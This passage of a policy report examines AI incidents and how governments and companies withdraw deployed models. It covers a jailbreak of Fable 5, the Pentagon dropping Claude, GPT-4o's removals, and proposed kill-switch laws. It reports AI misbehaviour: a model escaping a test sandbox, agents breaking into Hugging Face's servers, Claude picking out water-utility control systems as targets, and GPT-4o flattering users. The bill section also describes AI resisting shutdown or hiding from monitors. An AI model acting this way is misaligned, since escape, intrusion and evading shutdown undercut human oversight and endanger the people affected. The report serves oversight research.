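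On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the measures included independent audits and protection against AI entering systems without authorization. That protection looks like a response to the summer's break-ins, although officials had worried about AI hacking since Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April.

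The accord could affect AI already in use if an auditor found a fault in an existing model and the company chose to act on it. It did not require anyone to stop using or selling anything. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres, despite the concerns of people living near them, and had recently launched an AI tool for the government.

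Ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the main federal response was a set of promises by the companies, made alongside a commitment to build more. This would not have surprised writers who expect AI to be patched and kept, though they might not have expected OpenAI to pause its own training so readily.

### Larger hacks that drew less attention

The Hugging Face break-in was neither the first serious AI hacking incident nor the most harmful. Digital Spirits' August 2026 essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* asks why the break-in caused such a stir when officials and the media had largely ignored several earlier incidents.

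| Incident | Who directed the AI | Harm | Who told the public | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage with Claude, reported November 2025 | Chinese state hackers, with AI doing 80–90% of the work | Several successful break-ins among about 30 targets | Anthropic, in a special report | Front-page news, then one hearing shared with other topics |
| Hacking of the Mexican government, December 2025 to February 2026 | One or more hackers, with AI doing about 75% | Hundreds of millions of records stolen from nine agencies | Small security firms | Very little |
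| Escape of Claude Mythos Preview in a test, April 2026 | Nobody, for part of what it did | None known | Anthropic, deep in a 244-page document | Very little |
| JadePuffer ransomware, July 2026 | A criminal group, with AI carrying out the whole attack | Extortion | Sysdig, a security firm | Very little |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody | Some private data and code stolen | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Letters, a subpoena and a bill |

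The Mexican case did far more damage than the one at Hugging Face. The stolen records included taxpayers' finances and the personal details of domestic violence victims. The hackers also got into a large city's water utility. They had not set out to attack the systems that control physical equipment there, but Claude identified those systems as a valuable target. The hackers did not manage to disrupt the water supply. They had used both Claude and ChatGPT, and both stayed on sale.

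The essay's main explanation is that people pay attention when someone with authority tells them to. OpenAI and Anthropic presented the July incidents as important, while the Mexican case reached the public through little-known security firms. The essay adds that an AI escaping from a laboratory makes a good story.

Authority probably helped, but it doesn't explain the first row of the table well. Anthropic published a dedicated report on the Chinese espionage campaign and publicized it heavily, yet interest had still faded by the new year. The spies and the Mexican hackers were also human attackers using AI as a tool, so people could blame them. In the Hugging Face incident, people could blame only OpenAI. JadePuffer's AI worked without human direction during the attack, but a criminal was still behind it.

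The study of hazards by Burns and colleagues suggests another reason. It linked strong reactions to apparent incompetence and signs of worse to come, and hardly at all to casualties. The 2026 reaction fits those results well. OpenAI looked incompetent because it went days without noticing what its own models were doing, and a model that acts without instructions is a more worrying sign of things to come than a thief who uses AI as a tool. But the five cases differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most.

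If authority does matter, AI companies have considerable influence over which near misses become warning shots. Anthropic reported the Mythos Preview escape in a long technical document in April, but publicly announced its July incidents. Covino and colleagues note that a simulated user had told Mythos Preview to try to escape and that it didn't go on to hack anyone, so there was a fair case for treating the escape as less serious. But Anthropic made that judgment itself, which it could do because the failure happened in its own test. Nobody else would have noticed it, whereas people would notice a four-day blackout without being told.

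## Deployed AI that has been withdrawn, and for how long

OpenAI apparently kept Sol on sale after the Hugging Face break-in, but companies and governments have withdrawn other AI products that people were using. In the most dramatic case, a few weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic shut off its most capable model because of an order from the US government. The shutdown came on 12 June 2026, three days after the model launched.

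### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released the model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, so that they could find weaknesses in software before attackers did. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

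The government heard about this almost by accident, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought it up on 11 June during a call with White House officials on another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary.

Late the next afternoon, the Commerce Department put both versions under export controls. Under US rules, giving a foreign national access to a controlled AI model counts as exporting it, even if that person lives in the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign employees as well as its customers abroad. It still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models kept running, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable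 5* (2026).

On 26 June the government let about 100 approved companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. The fix was a single safety filter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says the filter stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

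Officials reportedly first demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts think are impossible, but they later accepted a patch for one bypass technique. If they had wanted Fable 5 gone for good, they could have held to their original demand.

### Competing accounts of the government's reasons

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened that Friday. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, and did not explain the threat. A person familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for being overconfident and said the order would never have come if the company had fixed the problem or paused access.

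They also disagree about the danger. Anthropic argued that the flaws were simple and that other models could find them too. It later reported that at least eight other models, some of them much weaker, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government had badly overreacted. She said the researchers had asked the kind of question that people defending a system normally ask.

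An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not exceed the level set by Mythos. That would be a good reason to treat Fable 5 differently if the technique could unlock Mythos's full hacking abilities, but Anthropic says it unlocked only abilities that weaker models also have.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company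 (Fortune, 2026).

This concern explains an order against foreign nationals better than the jailbreak does, since American criminals could have used the same technique. But export controls may have been the quickest legal tool available. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic since February over military use of its models. Amrith Ramkumar, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter interviewed by Sy and Hudgins, said many people were asking whether the order was about Anthropic or about all the most advanced American models. The public evidence doesn't settle this, so the case is best treated as a mix of politics and fear of harm.

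### What customers lost

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen midway and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, including some from Google, which sells a competing model, wrote to the government two days after the order, asking it to lift the ban. They complained that the order had taken "the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses while they still had a head start on attackers, and that the order shortened that head start.

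Even with good alternatives, switching took some work. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised businesses to look for software that might still be sending requests to the suspended models. It also advised them to check whether their promises to customers or industry rules required further review before they moved the work to Opus 4.8 or another model.

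These complaints are a poor measure of dependence. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but it had been out for even less time than Sol had when OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. They lost only what Fable 5 did better than those models, and had the trouble of switching.

For work that could wait, the loss was smaller still. In early testing, the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. A company about to start a similar job when Fable 5 went offline could have waited 18 days, done the work on the nineteenth, and still finished over a month sooner than its engineers would have. A security team trying to find a flaw before an attacker does can't wait, which may be why security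 firms were so prominent among the critics.

A loss this small could justify a short suspension even if the danger was slight, under the rule that weighs the harm prevented against the loss from withdrawal. The June case is therefore not evidence of what a government would do about a model that hospitals or banks had used for years. But it does show that a withdrawal may not last even when few people depend on the model. Hardly anyone needed Fable 5, but many people wanted it, and its maker could offer a quick repair.

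### The Pentagon's seven months

The US military had been using Claude for classified work since 2024 and depended on it far more than any business could have depended on Fable 5. Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military analyse intelligence and identify targets. Anthropic's July 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

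Claude was ordered removed because of a dispute over how it could be used, not because it had failed. The Pentagon wanted the right to use it for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on banning its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. After the two sides failed to agree, President Trump told all federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reports that Hegseth allowed six months for another provider to take over. A formal order on 6 March gave the Pentagon 180 days to remove Claude, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

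The United States went to war with Iran the day after Hegseth's announcement, and the military kept using the product that its leaders had just called a security risk. The dispute began before the war, so the removal was not a response to anything that happened in it, including the strike on a school in Minab. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic tools used in Iran operations.

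The 180 days ran out at the start of September, before the work was finished. On 10 September Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that about 90% of it was done and that Maven had switched months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he expected to finish by the end of the month. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) cites BBC sources who said that Claude was in use until early October, including for operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if other military systems kept Claude after Maven dropped it. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by 6 October, a little over seven months after the first order, according to the BBC report published that day in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

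It is hard to tell how much the military lost. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the switch had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The replacements came from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Nvidia. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude. But Michael was defending the department's decision, and Sankar's company sells software that lets customers switch between models. A former defence official told the BBC that systems like these are not "plug and play" and that removing them is painful.

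One serving official told Vincent that Claude at home could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government computers. The official blamed the delay mostly on the military's general-purpose AI platform, which didn't let people build agents or connect the AI to their email. Claude might have been almost as slow under the same restrictions.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one of the designations, along with the order that all federal agencies cut ties. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier after that ruling, according to Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering further review, according to Huamani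 (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Neither court was going to make the Pentagon keep using Claude. Anthropic still offered Claude to other federal agencies for a dollar per user. Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, reports that the company extended the offer to the end of October.

The Pentagon's withdrawal of Claude is the best example so far of an organisation giving up an AI system that it relied on heavily. Its dependence made the withdrawal much slower but didn't prevent it. The Pentagon took seven months and used Claude in a war in the meantime, whereas Anthropic cut off Fable 5's users within five hours of the government's letter. The Pentagon had rival models to switch to, so it never had to do without AI. Michael said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

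### ChatGPT in Italy

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. A bug had recently shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

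In April the authority published a list of conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI explained more clearly how it used personal data, gave people a way to object, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. This was strictly a suspension, and OpenAI could meet the terms without changing the model much.

Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, measured the block's effect by comparing more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries, using records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that get around internet blocks rose at the same time, so many people may have found another way to reach ChatGPT.

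A later version of the study, with over 36,000 programmers, found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The block may have helped some people by taking away a tool they used badly. Four months of use had not made Italian programmers dependent enough for the block to cause a clear and lasting loss of productivity.

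### Cruise's robotaxis

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. It said the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misled officials, who had not learned about the dragging at their first meeting with the company. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. It had been selling driverless rides in San Francisco for about 16 months, but passengers could easily take an ordinary taxi or a robotaxi from its rival Waymo.

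Within weeks, Cruise updated the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay stopped after a similar crash, but the driverless service did not return. The chief executive resigned, the company cut about a quarter of its staff, and in 2024 it resumed only limited driving with a human behind the wheel. That December, General Motors stopped funding robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

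The accident led to Cruise's suspension, which became permanent because its owner was unwilling to keep losing money. Otherwise, regulators might eventually have let Cruise return. The company's lack of candour probably did it as much damage as the accident, because the officials judging its repairs no longer trusted what it told them. Japan's nuclear operators had a similar problem after Fukushima. Waymo's cars kept running in San Francisco throughout, so robotaxis were still available there.

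### GPT-4o's two departures

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. It praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. OpenAI had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to reward agreement. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released the update because most other tests looked good.

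OpenAI began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o about three days after finishing the release, and the switch took roughly a day. Of these cases, this is the closest to a pure response to a model's bad behaviour. It was also a very easy withdrawal, because OpenAI could return users to the version they had been using the week before without interrupting their access to GPT-4o.

ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed its older models from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been available for 15 months. GPT-5 did better on most tests, but many people complained that it was colder or that it disrupted the way they worked. Some had treated GPT-4o as a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers, but free users did not get it back. He later admitted that removing models so suddenly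 when people depended on them had been a mistake.

These protests suggest that a more capable model is not an adequate fallback for people who value a particular model's personality. OpenAI had offered what it considered a better product at the same price, but some of the protesters were attached to the same warmth that had gone too far in April.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. It cited improvements in its newer models and low use, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Some of those users protested again, but OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides, so OpenAI may also have had other reasons to retire it.

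### Seven withdrawals compared

| Case | Trigger | In use for | Fallback | Cost to users | Time out of use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data leak, privacy law | 4 months | Other chatbots, ways around the block | Brief disruption | 4 weeks | New privacy measures |
| Cruise robotaxis, 2023 | Injury, misled regulators | 16 months | Taxis, Waymo | Slight | Permanent | Never returned |
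| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery | A few days | Previous version | Almost none | Permanent | Never returned |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Launch of GPT-5 | 15 months | GPT-5 | Disrupted work, emotional loss | Less than a week, for paying users | Protests |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Low use, according to OpenAI | 21 months | Newer models | Emotional loss for a small group | Permanent so far | Not returned |
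| Claude in US defence, 2026 | Contract dispute | Since 2024 | Rival models | Months of migration | Still out in October 2026 | Not returned |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Jailbreak, political distrust | 3 days | Older and rival models | Interrupted work, delays | 18 days | A new safety filter |

Actual harm or bad behaviour clearly prompted only two of these withdrawals, those of Cruise's robotaxis and the GPT-4o update. Italy acted partly because of a data leak and partly to enforce the law. With Fable 5, the government feared harm that had not yet happened, and politics may have influenced its decision. The other three withdrawals had commercial or political causes. They are evidence of what happens when people lose an AI system, but not of how people respond to a warning shot.

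How long a product had been in use does not predict how long it stayed withdrawn. Fable 5 and the GPT-4o update were both only days old when they were withdrawn, but only one came back. Having a fallback does not predict it either, because users had one in every case. These cases therefore cannot show what would happen if people had nothing to switch to.

How easily a company could fix the problem explains more. OpenAI satisfied Italy's regulator with some notices and forms, and Anthropic satisfied the Commerce Department with a filter. Anthropic could have ended the defence dispute only by accepting terms it had refused on principle. But Cruise fixed its software within weeks and still didn't return. A technical repair seems to bring a product back only if the fault is the main thing keeping it away and the people in charge trust the company.

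The effect of dependence is clearest in OpenAI's two withdrawals of GPT-4o. OpenAI restored the model the first time, when a large and angry group of customers wanted it back, but not the second time, when few people were using it. This fits the view that adoption decides the outcome. The Pentagon's case fits less well, since it gave up a product it had built into its most sensitive systems. It could do so because it depended mainly on having a capable model, and several other companies were eager to supply one.

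In all seven cases, people who lost one system could switch to another of the same kind, often within hours. The order against Fable 5 came closest to threatening a whole class of systems. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all releases of new frontier models. Older models would still have remained in service.

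## Whether governments and firms have the means to withdraw AI

The US government used export controls against Fable 5, and Italy used privacy law against ChatGPT. Legislators had written both laws for other purposes, and both shutdowns removed services that people could manage without for a few weeks. To withdraw AI from hospitals or power companies, a government would need a firmer legal basis, and it would need to know what could take over the AI's work.

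### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down its AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, though the draft is dated 13 July.

The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Few companies meet that test, according to Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. Those companies would have to keep the ability to cut off particular users, cut off everyone, or shut the system down completely.

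The department could issue an order once it decided that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The AI does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

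Only the first kind requires harm, so a near miss could be enough. But a four-day blackout that killed six hundred people might not count if the grid operator's software was a specialised system that cost $5 million to train.

The bill also excludes anything during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside such a test. The department could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents were inside another company's servers, but the bill doesn't settle this. The Fable 5 case fits the bill's terms even less well, because officials were worried about a way around the model's safeguards rather than anything the model had done on its own. Yet the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026),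 presents both cases as problems the bill addresses.

A company that received an order would have to obey as soon as practicable, preserve the model and its records, and tell users how the order might affect them. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. No reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

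Defying an order could cost a company $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. Each day's penalty would equal about two weeks' AI income for a company that only just met the revenue test, but only nine hours' income for one that earned $20 billion a year from its AI. The larger company could therefore afford to disobey for a while. The department could then ask the attorney general to take it to court.

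The bill sets no time limit for an order and no conditions for lifting one. An order could therefore become either a suspension or a withdrawal, and the company would have to negotiate its return, as Anthropic did in June.

### Two clauses about dependence

The department must consider a range of measures matched to the severity of the risk when it writes the detailed rules. These range from slowing the AI down to shutting it down, and include "transitioning an operation dependent on such technology to a backup system" or to an earlier version of the AI. The department must also consider the risk that any of these measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

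These clauses closely follow the approach of O'Brien and colleagues, and the bill uses their term "deployment corrections". But both clauses apply to writing the rules, before any emergency. The bill's provisions on emergency orders require only that the action be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.

Suppose an AI model does $150 million of damage at a bank, and ambulance services in thirty cities use the same model to send out crews. The decision whether to shut it down should depend on the ambulances as well as the bank. The department could consider the ambulances, and its rules might require it to, but the bill doesn't require it to consider them when it issues a shutdown order.

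The bill also puts every duty on the company that provides the AI and none on users such as ambulance services. The company can keep an earlier version ready, but it can't make sure that an ambulance service has enough dispatchers who know how to work without AI. Users would hear about an order only after the department had issued it, and possibly only when the AI stopped working.

### Prospects and objections

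In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he would have to introduce it again. He will have more influence next year, when Democrats control the House, because they elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November.

Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI. This is weak evidence that voters would accept a shutdown, because users lose nothing until somebody shuts the AI down.

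CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* makes the most detailed case against the bill, arguing that compulsory kill switches would build a weakness into banks, power grids and water systems. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to listen in, and researchers found a serious flaw in it within a year. The comparison is not very convincing, because the AI company would control the switch, and companies that host their own models can already cut customers off. Still, an attacker who took over a well-prepared shutdown procedure could do a lot of damage at once.

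The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) also warns of new risks to infrastructure, and recommends better testing, security and resilience. But resilience would make a shutdown less harmful, so it complements the bill more than it replaces it. A water company that can cope with losing its AI to a cyberattack can probably cope with a shutdown order too.

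CyberScoop raises a stronger objection, that other governments may not want to rely on American AI if Washington can have it switched off. But Washington has already had it switched off once, with an export-control letter that the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called "standardless". A law with defined triggers and a right of appeal might worry foreign customers less than the present situation does.

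DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would still need companies to cooperate. Bhargava expects the shutdown controls to be expensive to build, especially for existing systems. Even so, she says some businesses already ask for similar controls in their contracts with AI suppliers, because they can't unplug software that runs on someone else's computers.

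### Powers in Europe, Britain and California

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Under its AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a human overseer can halt them safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure. Organisations that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Perez (2026) objects in *The Law of Stop* that the Act does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need or when the system may return to use.

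The Act's product-safety powers are more definite. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, and the European Commission can demand the same for general-purpose models. In the Act, a "withdrawal" only stops a system from reaching new customers, while a "recall" takes it away from customers who already have it.

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an emergency shutdown power in 2026, with supporters from several parties. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would have let a minister shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, if AI had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Unlike the American bill, it provided for regular emergency exercises and a review before a data centre could restart. It would also have let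 the High Court award compensation.

But the amendment did not require the minister to weigh the harm that a shutdown would do. According to a UK government policy paper, data centres support patient records, emails and financial systems, and are critical to nearly all public services. Shutting one down could cause the kind of disruption the power was meant to prevent.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. A spokesperson quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) said that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is a good objection if the danger comes from abroad, but a British order could still remove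 a faulty model from British hospitals.

The government did not give up on controls altogether. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI that threatened national security. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment. A critical article, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that later regulations would set the details.

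Two years earlier, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". When doing so, they would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The federal bill attaches that duty to the writing of rules rather than to the shutdown itself. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*). He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not people used them for anything risky, and CyberScoop makes a similar complaint about the federal bill.

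| Measure | Who could order a shutdown | Trigger | Provision for dependence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, US | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | Backups and infrastructure, when writing the rules | In committee |
| AI Act, EU | National authorities, European Commission | Serious risk, such as to health or safety | High-risk systems must halt safely | Law |
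| Amendment NC12, UK | A government minister | A catastrophic risk involving AI | Exercises, review before restart | Opposed by the government |
| SB 1047, California | The developer | None specified | Developer considers infrastructure | Vetoed |

### Why people may not press the button

Perez argues that a stop button is useful only if someone has the authority to press it, knows what evidence would justify doing so, and can expect others to accept that judgment. Even a simple button that anyone can press may go unused. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston. His shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat, and he died ten days later. Riders had passed him for more than twenty minutes, but nobody pressed the marked stop button right beside them until a transit worker arrived.

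Training and clear rules don't solve the problem either. Airlines tell pilots to abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast or too high. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, has found that they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches. Pilots have the authority and skill to go around, but most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, and each safe landing makes it easier to carry on the next time.

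Someone in charge of a grid operator's AI would face a similar choice. Suppose an alarming fault means a 2% chance of disaster if the AI keeps running overnight. Stopping it would certainly cause disruption, and 98 times out of 100 there would have been no disaster, so the person who stopped it would usually look foolish, even if a 2% risk was far too high to accept. It helps to settle the threshold in advance, as OpenAI did with its 30-minute rule for serious alerts.

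To see how often anyone stops harmful AI, Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 incidents from a public database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nothing stopped the AI. Where someone could have stopped it, they usually lacked legal authority in cases such as fraud and biased risk scores, and technical means in cases involving vehicles and robots. The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to stop AI, because an AI that someone stops before it does any harm may never appear in the database.

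Perez also examined forty laws, policies and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when the AI could start again.

Shutting down an AI too suddenly can also be dangerous. A chemical plant that shuts down in the wrong order can release the substances its operators were trying to contain. Similarly, the operators of a power grid controlled by AI would need a tested sequence for handing over control, and a law that simply ordered them to switch the AI off at once could cause a blackout.

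### How well fallbacks work

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a shutdown order could interrupt a business that had no backup system for switching to another model. There is little direct evidence about how many organisations have such a backup. In a 2024 UK government survey on cybersecurity, only 22% of businesses had a formal incident response plan, although 73% of large businesses did, and these plans may not work in practice.

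An older model from the same company is usually the quickest fallback, and customers who lost Fable 5 could use one the same day. Switching to a rival's model takes more work, and rivals may not have enough computing capacity for every customer. Suppose one company handles 40% of all AI requests, and its competitors handle the other 60% using four fifths of their capacity. The competitors could take on another 15% of all requests, leaving 25% unserved. The first company could use its own computers to run older models, unless the order covered those too.

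Rival services can also fail together. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted thousands of online services, including those of British banks, for much of a day. A business that ran both its main AI model and its backup there would have lost both. AI services have had outages of their own, but these have usually lasted only hours, which is too short to show whether an organisation can do without AI.

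Failures of ordinary software have tested manual procedures more thoroughly. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update within 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of them one at a time. Family doctors in England went back to paper records and handwritten prescriptions. Most airlines recovered within a few days, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights, partly because its software for assigning crews couldn't catch up with the changes.

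The loss of Change Healthcare in February 2024 was closer to a withdrawal because it lasted for weeks. The company processed insurance claims for much of the American health system, and it shut down its systems after a ransomware attack. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in approving treatment. About two thirds said switching to another claims processor was difficult. The hospitals stayed open through a lot of manual work and billions of dollars in emergency loans.

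These organisations still had people who could do the work, but people who use AI may lose those skills. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on colonoscopies at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot precancerous growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could explain some of the difference. But if AI caused the decline, a hospital that withdrew it would get worse results than it did before adopting it.

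Rehearsals could reveal this kind of decline in time to correct it. A hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI every week, and a grid operator could run its network by hand for one night a month. Both would have to accept slightly worse or more expensive service in normal times. In return, they would learn how long they could manage without the AI, which a government would need to know before ordering a shutdown.

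### Models that anyone can download

A company that hosts its own model can cut off every customer at once. It can't do this if it has published the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone can run a copy on their own computers. The company can delete the original files, and websites such as Hugging Face can stop offering them, but existing copies will keep working. These copies run without a connection to the developer, so there may be no record of who has one.

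The AI Kill Switch Act would do little about these copies. It covers companies that offer AI to others, so it would not cover a business that downloaded a model for its own staff. The department must consider how developers release their weights when it updates the bill's definitions, but this is only one factor. SB 1047 had a similar limit, because its "full shutdown" applied only to copies the developer controlled.

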